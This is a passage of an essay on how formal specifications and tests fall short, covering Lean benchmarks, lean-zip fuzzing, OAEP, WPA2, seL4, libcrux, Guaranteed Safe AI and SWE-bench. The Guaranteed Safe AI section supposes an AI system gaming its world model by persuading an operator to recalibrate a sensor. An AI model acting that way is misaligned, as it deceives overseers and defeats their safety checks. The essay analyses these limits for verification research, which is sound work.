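A 400-line script found three bad labels among 64 specifications, which suggests that there are many more. Researchers have since examined VERINA and CLEVER, two collections of Lean specifications that people wrote as the right answers for testing AI systems.

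Feng (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, describes a method similar to Lahiri's. It makes small random changes to a correct output, but evaluates the postcondition directly on each altered output, without a proof. Feng found that 13 of 188 specifications from VERINA and 18 of 104 from CLEVER were too weak, about one in ten overall. The teams behind the two collections acknowledged the mistakes.

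One of the VERINA exercises is to find the last position of a value in a sorted list, or return −1 if it isn't there. Positions start at 0. The specification has two parts:

- If the result is 0 or more, the value is at that position and doesn't occur later.
- If the result is −1, the value isn't in the list.

Neither part applies if the result is −2, so a program that ignores its input and always returns −2 would satisfy the specification for every list. The specification also has a mistake involving Lean's default values, like those that can make a mathematical statement meaningless. When the list is empty and the value is 0, the specification allows the answer 0, because Lean returns 0 for any position beyond the end of a list.

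An exercise in CLEVER asks for a number in binary with "db" at each end, so 32 becomes "db100000db". The specification converts each character to a digit by subtracting 48, the character code of "0". The code of "/" is 47, so the subtraction should give −1, but Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero and the result is 0. The specification therefore accepts "db/db" as the binary form of zero. Changing one character of the correct answer reveals this error quickly, but testing random strings would almost never reveal it because very few begin and end with "db".

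One in ten was a large underestimate, at least for CLEVER. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI systems try to solve all 161 of its exercises and report anything that made an exercise impossible. They judged 80 of the specifications wrong. Another 13 specifications followed one of several reasonable readings of the English description, such as "remove duplicates". The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all these findings.

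These exercises are short, so they don't show that half the specifications in working systems are wrong too. But they are also the easiest case, because the descriptions were simple and the people who wrote the specifications knew that others would rely on them as the right answers.

CLEVER grades an AI system's specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to a human-written one. This method rejects good specifications when the human one is wrong, and it can also accept bad ones. Sosso and colleagues point out that if no program can satisfy either specification, the two are logically equivalent even if they describe different tasks.

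### Changing the specification instead of the output

Verified systems built for practical use also turn out to have specifications that are too weak. Goldweber and colleagues tested the specifications of six such systems, all written in Dafny, and found ten mistakes, at least one in each system. The developers confirmed them.

One of their tools simply flags any postcondition that ignores the input or part of the output. The sorting specification that requires only ascending order gets the highest warning, because it never mentions the list to be sorted. The tool also led to the discovery of a mistake in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The library's encryption function returns a result with many parts, and the specification covered only some of them. An encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message would have passed, and so would a decryption function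 that did the same.

Another tool requires a program that already has a proof:

1. It changes one symbol in the specification, for example from "at most" to "less than".
2. It discards the new version if it is no stricter than the original, or if it is vacuous.
3. It runs the existing proof again with the new version.

If the proof still succeeds with the changed specification, the program does something that the original specification didn't require. Somebody then has to decide whether that matters. It did in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server whose specification for writing to a file allowed the server to always report an error and never write anything. The developers already knew about this problem. Across all the experiments, 61 changed specifications survived these steps, and Goldweber and colleagues considered 13 of them false alarms. Testing took seconds for a small example and more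 than three hours on a cluster of 21 servers for the largest system.

Unlike Lahiri's, this approach doesn't need a person to supply correct outputs, but it infers what people want from the program. If the program and the specification share a mistake, every stricter specification may fail, and the tool will then report nothing. De Millo and colleagues' 1979 condition, that the program and specification be derived independently, therefore applies here too.

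In the five cases the simple tool found, the existing program appeared to do what was wanted, even where the specification didn't require it. To confirm each mistake in the specification, Goldweber and colleagues wrote a faulty replacement and showed that the proof still succeeded.

### The round-trip theorem of lean-zip

The Lean version of zlib that Claude wrote is called lean-zip. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, ran the experiment. The main theorem is about lean-zip's own functions, but the requirement can be stated for any pair of functions:

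```lean
def RoundTrip (compress : ByteArray → UInt8 → ByteArray)
    (decompress : ByteArray → Except String ByteArray) : Prop :=
  ∀ (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8),
    data.size < 1073741824 →
      decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

`data` is the file, and `level` is a setting that trades speed against size. The last line is the round trip, and `.ok` means the decompressor didn't report an error. The round trip has to hold for every file below the size limit and at every level.

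Lean can also confirm that a do-nothing pair, which returns every file unchanged, satisfies it:

```lean
theorem doNothing_passes :
    RoundTrip (fun data _ => data) (fun data => .ok data) :=
  fun _ _ _ => rfl
```

The proof is a single word, `rfl`, because the two sides of the equation are identical.

Requiring the compressed file to be smaller than the original would make the specification too strong, because no lossless compressor can shrink every file. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 files with fewer bits, including the empty one. If a compressor shrank every file of n bits, at least two of them would compress to the same file, and no decompressor could restore both. A better repair would be to require the compressed file to follow a formal description of the zlib format. That would make the specification much longer, and somebody would have to compare it with the published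 standard.

Lean-zip has more support than this one theorem. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude also proved that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original in two related formats, gzip and raw DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib and gzip share. The do-nothing pair would satisfy those theorems too, but testing rules it out. A decompressor that does nothing fails on the first real zlib file, and lean-zip passed zlib's existing tests. As of February 2026, Morrison's experiment was continuing with a faster version and a proof that it matches the first one.

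Slides that Lean's developers presented in June 2026 show a later theorem without the fixed size limit. The person calling the decompressor chooses a maximum output size, and the guarantee covers any file up to that size.

The library also does a lot that the round-trip theorem doesn't cover. The *lean-zip* repository's front page lists functions for handling a stream of data piece by piece, for another compression format, Zstandard, and for packing and unpacking tar and ZIP archives. It also warns of two problems that the theorem doesn't rule out. The streaming functions have no built-in limit on their output, so programs that handle untrusted data have to keep track of the total themselves. Someone with access to the computer could also redirect a file while lean-zip is unpacking an archive, by swapping a folder for a link at the right moment.

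### What 105 million test runs found

In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported an attempt to break lean-zip using a Claude agent. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. The theorems and documentation were removed so that the agent wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up early. The parts that call the original C library were also removed.

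The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also hand-wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

| Part of the system | What had been proved | What the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression code | the round trip and related properties | no memory errors |
| ZIP archive parser | nothing | a crash |
| Lean's runtime, which every Lean program uses | nothing | a buffer overflow |

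A ZIP archive records the size of each file inside it. The crash occurred because lean-zip's parser tried to set aside that much memory without checking whether the number was plausible. A 156-byte archive could list a file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would run out of memory. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the archive.

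The buffer overflow was more serious because it affected every version of Lean up to that point. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23. That doesn't fit, so the computer keeps only the 23. The runtime would then allocate 23 bytes but could read in a practically unlimited number, which could overwrite other data in memory.

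A 156-byte ZIP archive could trigger this too, because the parser passed the size stated in the archive directly to the runtime. A specification requiring the parser to reject any size larger than the archive would have caught the crash and prevented the archive from triggering the runtime bug this way. Other Lean programs could still have triggered the runtime bug.

Both faults were outside the proofs, although the post's title suggests that Lean approved a faulty program. Fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code. That result is impressive, but the round-trip theorem explains less of it than it might seem to, because the theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and most of the inputs a fuzzer gives a decompressor are not such files. Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors in any Lean program, probably deserves much of the credit. The agent also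 credited the type system, without knowing about the proofs.

Memory safety can also serve as the specification. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used it for parts of another compression library. AI agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the specifications. Memory safety alone allows a decoder that always returns an empty file, which the round trip rules out, but the round trip allows a decoder that handles good files correctly and overwrites memory when it gets a bad one.

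### Csmith and CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. In a study published in 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to find ones that a compiler handles wrongly.

Two later accounts of the study emphasize different things. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Csmith found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in the verified parts that optimize code. Goldweber and colleagues write that the study found two bugs in CompCert that were due to under-specification. These accounts can both be true, since a compiler can have both an unverified part and an incomplete specification. But the two problems need different repairs. Someone has to extend the proof to cover an unverified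 front end. If the specification is missing a condition, someone first has to notice that, and more proving against the same specification won't help.

AI has made it much less work to prove that a program meets its specification. In November 2026, *CompCert4Lean* described how parallel coding agents had ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. If a specification is missing a condition, a faithful port of it will be missing that condition too.

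## What security and safety properties assume

Anyone can check a sorting function by comparing its output with its input, but a system's security depends on every possible attacker failing. Somebody therefore has to define the threat model, which is what an attacker can see and do, and decide what counts as a successful attack. A security proof covers every attacker who stays within the threat model, including those who use tricks nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover attackers who step outside the model, which gives them a reason to do so. For example, lean-zip's proofs didn't cover the parser that opened archives, so an attacker could target the parser with an archive without contradicting the proofs.

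Cryptographers usually write a threat model as a game. Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, describes the standard one for public-key encryption, in which anybody can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it:

1. The attacker receives the public key.
2. The attacker submits any ciphertexts (encrypted messages) they like and sees what they decrypt to.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length and receives an encryption of one of them, picked at random. This is the target.
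4. The attacker can have more ciphertexts decrypted, but not the target itself.
5. The attacker guesses which message the target contains.

If the attacker guesses correctly with probability p, their advantage is |p − ½|. An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin has an advantage of 0, and one who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The encryption is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible.

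The game lets the attacker decrypt messages because a server that decrypts whatever arrives and reacts to the contents can give much the same help. Without stage 4, the game describes a "lunchtime attack", as if the attacker could use the owner's computer over lunch but had to leave before the target message arrived. Shoup calls security against only this attack insufficient for many applications.

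### OAEP encryption

In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proposed OAEP, a way of scrambling a message before encrypting it with a function such as RSA, which anyone can compute but only the key holder can reverse. OAEP with RSA became an industry standard, partly because people believed it was provably secure in the full game.

OAEP uses two hash functions, G and H, which turn a string of bits into another that looks random. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so applying the same string twice restores the original. To encrypt a message x, the sender picks a random string r and computes:

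- s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by a block of zeros)
- t = H(s) ⊕ r
- y = f(s followed by t), where f is the RSA function or another like it

The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing. The zeros should make it very hard to produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside. Bellare and Rogaway proved a version of this, but Shoup pointed out in 2001 that their version gives security only against lunchtime attacks, and nobody had proved the stronger property.

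The 1994 argument was that access to decryption doesn't help the attacker, because anyone who kept a record of the values the attacker had put into G and H could answer the decryption requests without the private key. The argument works until the attacker receives the target ciphertext. Whoever made the target also applied G to a random string r\* that the attacker has never seen, and the attacker may be able to make a new ciphertext that reuses r\*.

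Suppose the target contains the message x\* and has halves s\* and t\*. The attacker flips chosen bits, Δ, in the message part of s\* to get s, and replaces t\* with t = t\* ⊕ H(s\*) ⊕ H(s). When the receiver computes H(s) ⊕ t, the two copies of H(s) cancel, leaving H(s\*) ⊕ t\*, which is r\*. The zeros are unchanged, so the receiver accepts the ciphertext and returns x\* ⊕ Δ. The attacker then flips the same bits back to recover x\*.

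This breaks the proof, because the record of the attacker's hash queries doesn't contain r\* and so isn't enough to answer the request. It isn't an attack on OAEP as people use it, because Shoup's imagined attacker finds s\* and t\* by reversing f, which is supposed to be infeasible. Shoup went on to show that no proof of the usual kind can work for every suitable f.

The OAEP proof covered an attacker who loses access to decryption before the target ciphertext arrives, but users wanted protection from one who keeps it. A proof assistant can catch this sort of missing step if the theorem states the full game. If the theorem left out stage 4, in which the attacker still has access to decryption after receiving the target, the kernel would accept the proof, and the theorem could still be called `oaep_secure`.

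OAEP with RSA turned out to be fine, "essentially by accident, rather than by design", as Shoup writes. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, proved the stronger property using a special feature of RSA, which is that anyone who can recover s from the ciphertext can recover the whole input. Their proof treats the hash functions as truly random, which real ones aren't. Its guarantee is also weak in practice. The proof turns a successful attacker into a program that breaks RSA, but the program's extra running time, counted in RSA computations, can reach the number of queries to G multiplied by the number of queries to H. For an attacker who makes 2⁶⁰ queries to each, that is 2¹²⁰ computations. Factoring a 1,024-bit key by known methods takes less work, so the theorem doesn't rule out such an attacker for keys of that size.

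Even the full game assumes that when the receiver rejects a bad ciphertext, the attacker learns only that it was rejected. A real program may also reveal which step failed, through an error message or the time it takes to respond. Manger's *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* shows how to use this leak to recover a message in slightly more than log₂ n queries, where n is the RSA modulus, or a little over two thousand queries for a 2,048-bit key. The attack is consistent with the theorem by Fujisaki and colleagues, because the attacker in that theorem never learns why a ciphertext was rejected.

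### The WPA2 handshake

The WPA2 protocol protected most Wi-Fi traffic in the 2010s. When a laptop joins a network, it already shares a secret with the access point, such as one derived from the password, and the two use a four-message handshake to turn that secret into a fresh key. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) describes the steps. The two sides exchange random numbers and each computes the key. When the third message arrives, the laptop installs the key, sets a packet counter to zero and confirms with the fourth message. If the access point doesn't receive the confirmation, it sends the third message again.

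In 2005, researchers published proof sketches showing that the core of the WPA2 handshake keeps the key secret and confirms that each side is who it claims to be. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without violating either property. Their attacker sits between the laptop and the access point and blocks the fourth message. The access point then resends the third, and the laptop installs the same key again, which resets the packet counter to zero.

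That is a serious problem because WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a string of bits, the keystream, that depends only on the key and the counter. Two packets with the same key and counter get the same keystream. In a four-bit example, suppose the keystream is 1011:

| | Message | Ciphertext (message ⊕ 1011) |
|---|---|---|
| Packet 1 | 0110 | 1101 |
| Packet 2 | 0011 | 1000 |

An attacker who knows that packet 1 contains 0110 can compute 1101 ⊕ 1000 ⊕ 0110 and get 0011, the content of packet 2. The keystream cancels, so the attacker doesn't need the key. Real network traffic contains many predictable packets to start from.

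WPA2 users wanted their traffic to stay private, which takes more than a secret key. The encryption method also requires that nobody use the same key and counter twice. The handshake's proof didn't guarantee this precondition, because it didn't model when a device installs the key or how often. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green asks how the attack got past a formal proof. He answers that people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately but apparently not the two together. *How do people find bugs?* (2020) quotes this answer and contrasts WPA2 with OCB2, an encryption scheme that attackers could break because its proof didn't match its actual construction. Better checking of the proof might have saved OCB2 by catching that mismatch, but it would not have saved WPA2.

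Vanhoef found the problem while rereading the OpenBSD operating system's code for another paper. He noticed the call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. The call could run twice even without an attacker, when radio noise destroyed the fourth message.

Attempts to repair the protocol without a better model left it open to attack. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures in 2017, supported by informal arguments, and the IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the same two researchers found ways around both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks, using an automated prover called Tamarin. The model covers the handshake, the encryption, the separate handshake for broadcast keys, and a power-saving mode that looks irrelevant to security but had made some attacks possible.

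Tamarin's attacker can read, block and send any message on the network. But Tamarin models traditionally assumed perfect encryption, meaning that nobody learns anything from a ciphertext without the key. Under that assumption, resetting the counter is harmless, so Cremers and colleagues had to add rules that let the attacker exploit a repeated counter. They then reproduced the 2017 attacks in a model without the countermeasures, and proved that with certain countermeasures the keys stay secret and the handshake authenticates both sides.

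A good way to test a threat model is to check that it reproduces a known attack, much as you can test a postcondition by checking that it rejects a known wrong answer. This test is limited, since the 2005 model would have reproduced every attack its creators had in mind.

### seL4 and timing channels

The seL4 kernel keeps programs on the same computer apart, so that an attacker who takes over one of them can't read or change the others. Its confidentiality proof is about reading. On August 21, 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's proofs, announced that it had completed this proof for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. The announcement links to a list of assumptions, which is unusually frank. These are the main ones from seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

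| Assumption | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | about 340 lines on Arm, and a similar amount on other architectures |
| The kernel has started up correctly | about 1,200 lines of boot code |
| The hardware works as documented | faults, tampering and use outside its operating conditions |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | low-level code that people review by hand |
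| Devices that write directly to memory behave | a faulty network driver, for example, could overwrite the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow | timing channels |

The last assumption applies only to the confidentiality proof, and a note in the list says, "We know this not to be the case." A timing channel leaks information through how long something takes. For example, two programs may share a cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. One program can fill the cache to send a 1 and leave it alone to send a 0. The other recovers the bits by timing its own memory accesses, without either program reading the other's memory. At a thousand bits a second, a 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second.

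Confidentiality proofs can miss this because they compare runs that differ only in the secret and show that an outsider observes the same thing. Somebody has to decide what counts as an observation. This toy version in Lean leaves out almost everything that makes the real theorem hard:

```lean
def NoLeak {Secret View : Type} (observe : Secret → View) : Prop :=
  ∀ a b : Secret, observe a = observe b

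def reply (_ : Nat) : String := "done"

def replyAndTime (secret : Nat) : String × Nat := ("done", secret)

theorem reply_passes : NoLeak reply := fun _ _ => rfl

theorem replyAndTime_fails : ¬ NoLeak replyAndTime :=
  fun h => by
    have := h 0 1
    simp [replyAndTime] at this
```

Both functions describe the same program, which always answers "done" but whose running time in milliseconds equals the secret number. Lean accepts the proof that the program doesn't leak to an outsider who sees only the answer, but an outsider who can also time the program learns the secret. `NoLeak` is the same in both theorems, so a reader who checked only that definition would miss the difference.

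The seL4 theorem is that secrets don't leak through the kernel's storage, but many users want them not to leak at all. The project says that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because a complete list lets people see exactly what remains to be checked. That is a fair description of the benefit, since reviewing 1,500 lines of assembly and boot code is manageable. But the timing assumption differs from the others on the list, because making it true requires changing how the system uses the hardware, not just reviewing code.

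Researchers are working on that under the name "time protection". *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) states that the proofs depend entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, which makes the chipmaker's description of its processor part of the specification. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) still listed formalizing and verifying the kernel's newer mechanisms for one-way communication among the next steps.

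Timing can matter even without an attacker. The slides for *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) explain that timing needs its own guarantee because a proof that the kernel meets its specification doesn't establish how long it takes. They also list verification for multicore processors as in progress. The seL4 project warns that not every property holds on every platform and configuration, so the claim "seL4 is verified" is incomplete without the processor and configuration.

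### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptographic software suits formal proof because small arithmetic mistakes can be disastrous and the standards are already close to mathematics. Libcrux, a library from the company Cryspen, is written in Rust and partly verified in F\*, a language for writing programs and proofs. It includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist attacks by quantum computers.

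On February 5, 2026, Nadim Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that libcrux was still a pre-release library, only some of its modules were verified, and nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He described a similar pattern in HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F\*. Bugs usually appeared in the small amount of unverified code around it, although the team had found a mistake in the specifications twice in nine years.

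Symbolic Software answered the same day with three more findings, this time in the specifications and proofs. The simplest concerns ML-KEM's decompression step, which scales a d-bit number x to a range of 3,329 values. The standard requires 3,329 × x / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. Programmers round a division by first adding half the divisor to the numerator, which here means adding half of 2ᵈ. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for the compression step, where the divisor is 3,329.

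| d | x | Libcrux specification | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", gives the first three rows. It states that the two formulas disagree on every input for each of the five values of d it lists. This is true for four of them, but when d is 11, the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including zero. The mistake is still real, and anyone who had tried the specification on zero with a smaller d would have noticed it.

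The Rust code was correct, so this mistake didn't put users' keys at risk. It should have been easy to catch, because any attempt to prove that the code met the specification would have failed. But the project's settings made F\* accept the relevant module without proof, much as `sorry` does in Lean. Nobody compared the two versions, and the specification had been wrong since August 2024.

A lemma about reading 12-bit numbers, another of the findings, has the same problem. It stated that each number fits in a single bit, though 12-bit numbers go up to 4,095. The default build skipped the lemma's module because it was slow to check, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that included it. The project's documentation still listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that all of the code must be reverified before any change is merged. That is consistent with Symbolic Software's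 finding only if "all" meant everything the default build checks.

A later post by Symbolic Software (2026) describes a mistake with wider consequences in ML-DSA, a signature method. F\* can't check how a processor behaves, so the proofs take descriptions of the processor's instructions as axioms. One description of a multiplication was wrong, so the axioms were false and the proofs that relied on them were unsound.

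Kobeissi has an interest in the dispute, since his company sells cryptographic audits and says that Cryspen blocked its account. But he gives file names and line numbers, and Cryspen fixed two other ML-DSA bugs in March, crediting their discoverer. The latest version of his paper, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), brings the total to thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. So Bhargavan was right about where most bugs are, but the claim that the verified part had none was refuted in less than a day.

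One of the nine repeats the WPA2 failure. A related library numbers its messages with a 32-bit counter, which returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and starts reusing old values with the same key. A proof that the encryption function computes what the standard prescribes would still hold, because it only establishes the right output for each key and counter. Users want their messages to stay secret, which also requires the caller never to repeat a counter with the same key. Bhargavan also says that Cryspen doesn't prove the compiled code free of side channels such as timing, because a compiler can turn code that always takes the same time into code that doesn't.

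Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but thought Amazon managed them better because it runs the proofs automatically and documents what they cover.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of proof to AI systems that act in the physical world, an approach they called "Guaranteed Safe AI". A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. If the world model holds, a verifier's proof shows that the system meets the specification, or limits the probability that the system violates it. In the traffic light example, people would write both R and W in a formal language. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this approach.

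A made-up example shows why the idea is attractive. An AI system heats a tank of water that must never go above 90 °C. The world model contains these assumptions:

- The heater warms the water by at most half a degree per second.
- The water stops warming as soon as the heater is off.
- A sensor gives the true temperature every ten seconds.

A simple device between the AI system and the heater switches the heater off whenever the sensor reads 85 °C or more. If the reading is below 85, the water can warm by at most 5 degrees before the next reading, so it stays below 90. If the reading is 85 or more, the water gets no hotter. As long as the water starts below 85 °C, the proof covers any command the AI system might send to the heater, and nobody has to understand how the system works inside.

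Andrew Dickson objected that harm and the physical world are hard to specify in this way. The tank is easy because "too hot" can be defined as a temperature and heating water is simple physics. For an AI system that designs medicines, the safety specification would have to define harm to a patient, including whether a serious side effect is acceptable when the disease is worse. The world model would have to describe the human body well enough to predict which molecules cause that harm. Biologists don't have such a model, which is partly why they need so many clinical trials.

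Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what happens. The proof then holds if reality falls anywhere within that range. If the tank's sensor might read up to 2 degrees too low, the device can switch the heater off at 83 °C instead of 85. Engineers already treat uncertain measurements this way, and the approach answers the claim that a proof needs a perfect model.

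But a wide margin also restricts what the system can do. If the sensor might be off by 20 degrees, the limit falls to 65 °C, and the tank may no longer be useful. For medicines, a range wide enough to include everything the body might do would probably rule out every new molecule. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether, in a particular field, anyone can find a range wide enough to be true and narrow enough to let the system do its job. That seems achievable for tanks and perhaps for power grids. It is hard to see how anyone could do it soon for the human body, and harder still for a system whose actions are conversations with people.

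A guarantee stated as a probability has the same problem. If the chance of an accident is one in a million per year within the world model, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall upper limit on the chance of an accident is about 1%. An AI system rewarded for heating water quickly might also find whatever the model omits, as an attacker would. It could, for instance, persuade an operator to recalibrate the sensor. The device would still switch the heater off at a reading of 85 °C, whatever the real temperature was.

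The newsletter Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025) was called *Progress in GSAI* until late that year. Its writer still liked the original proposal but found it "very scifi", and saw more value in fairly easy, uncontroversial work on AI security that nobody does by default. The writer also thought the word "guarantee" failed to suggest "swiss cheese", which means stacking imperfect protections so that their holes don't line up. One newsletter's change of name is weak evidence about the proposal's prospects, but the reasons are sensible. The writer uses the term "world-spec gap" for the fact that formal methods don't rule out side-channel attacks, and treats finding out what people want as a separate problem, important enough to deserve its own organization.

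The seL4 developers, who have more experience with such proofs than almost anyone, don't expect the gap to close completely. Their last assumptions are about the physical world, and they write that people have to validate these by other means. For the tank, that would mean putting a second thermometer in the water.

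## Tests as specifications: wrong and incomplete expected results

Most software has no formal specification, so its developers check it against a test suite. A test suite is also a specification, made of examples. Take a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, which Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use to explain the subject. Leap years are divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. Three tests of the function amount to this specification:

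```lean
def PassesTests (isLeap : Nat → Bool) : Prop :=
  isLeap 2023 = false ∧ isLeap 2024 = true ∧ isLeap 1900 = false
```

A test suite that checks a leap-year function on only three years allows either answer for every other year, so it is too weak a specification. If 2024 is the only leap year tested, a function that returns true only for 2024 would pass.

A test's expected result can also be wrong. If the last test expected true for 1900, the specification would be too strong, because every correct program would fail, and also too weak, because a program that counts every fourth year as a leap year would pass.

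### Where the expected answer comes from

Barr and colleagues use the name "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones. Anyone can look up a leap year. For many real programs, nobody knows the right output in advance, and working it out by hand costs too much. Testers therefore use several kinds of oracle, most of which don't require the exact answer. Here is how each might deal with a program that counts every fourth year:

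| Kind of oracle | Leap-year example | Does it catch the faulty program? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1900 gives false | yes, though the same kind of test for 2024 would not |
| Assertion, a condition that every output must meet | any year reported as a leap year is divisible by 4 | no |
| Reference program | the answer matches another calendar program's | only if the other program has the century rule |
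| Relation between outputs | a year and the year 400 years later get the same answer | no |

Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models write or apply. They sorted the oracles by what supports their verdicts, such as a written requirement, a separate program or the model's own knowledge. Two identical tests can have very different support. A leap-year test that expects "false" for 1900 is a good test if that answer comes from the rules of the calendar. If someone copied the answer from the program's output, the test can detect later changes but not a mistake that was already there. In just over half of the studies, the oracle reached its verdict without any specification.

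### A wrong patch that passes and a right one that fails

The best evidence about faulty tests comes from SWE-bench, a set of problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives an issue (a bug report or request) and the code as it was at the time, and writes a patch to resolve it. The grader runs tests that the system hasn't seen, including those that came with the human fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to report progress.

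The projects' developers wrote these tests to check one particular patch. On SWE-bench, the same tests have to separate every acceptable patch from every unacceptable one.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django had to start a database program and pass it the password through an environment variable, which must be text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, such as "secret", so 25 AI-written patches without the conversion passed. Those patches would fail for anyone whose settings contained the password as a number, such as 12345.

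The opposite error affected a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations such as x⁵ = 289 modulo 17, where only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. Since 289 is 17 × 17, its remainder is zero, and x = 0 is a solution. According to the issue, the function leaves this solution out. A patch that adds it fully resolves the issue but still fails the tests, because the human fix resolved three issues at once and the tests cover all three.

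### OpenAI's audits

Both the SymPy example and the following count come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them:

- In 49, the tests enforced details of the implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails.
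- In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description leaves out, as in the SymPy problem.
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some systems passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, but the model's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or descriptions from the benchmark, which showed that the models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected this exposure, so it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and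 recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted only a few months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken too. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and engineers working separately found 249. OpenAI now uses the term "underspecified prompts" for what it had called tests that were too "wide". Both terms describe the same mismatch between the tests and the description, since rewriting either one could remove it.

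The first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct patches but miss tests that accept wrong ones. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its models' failures are the benchmark's fault.

### Adding tests and scoring again

Other researchers looked for the opposite error by grading accepted patches again with more tests. SWE-bench ran only the test files that the human fix had changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of each project's own tests, and on average 7.8% of the accepted patches from three AI tools failed. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests written by a language model and found 345 wrongly accepted patches across two versions of the benchmark.

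Yu and colleagues went further. Their system first has a language model write tests for the code that a patch affects. It then asks the model for plausible but wrong patches that pass all the tests so far, and for new tests that reject them. This resembles measuring a specification by altering correct outputs, except that here the model alters the program. They applied the new tests to 11,041 patches that the 30 leading AI systems had written and SWE-bench Verified had accepted:

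| Added tests | Patches rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | 105 | 1% |
| Yu and colleagues, leaving out 53 problems whose new tests were too strict | 1,683 | 15% |
| Yu and colleagues, after repairing those tests by hand | 2,184 | 20% |

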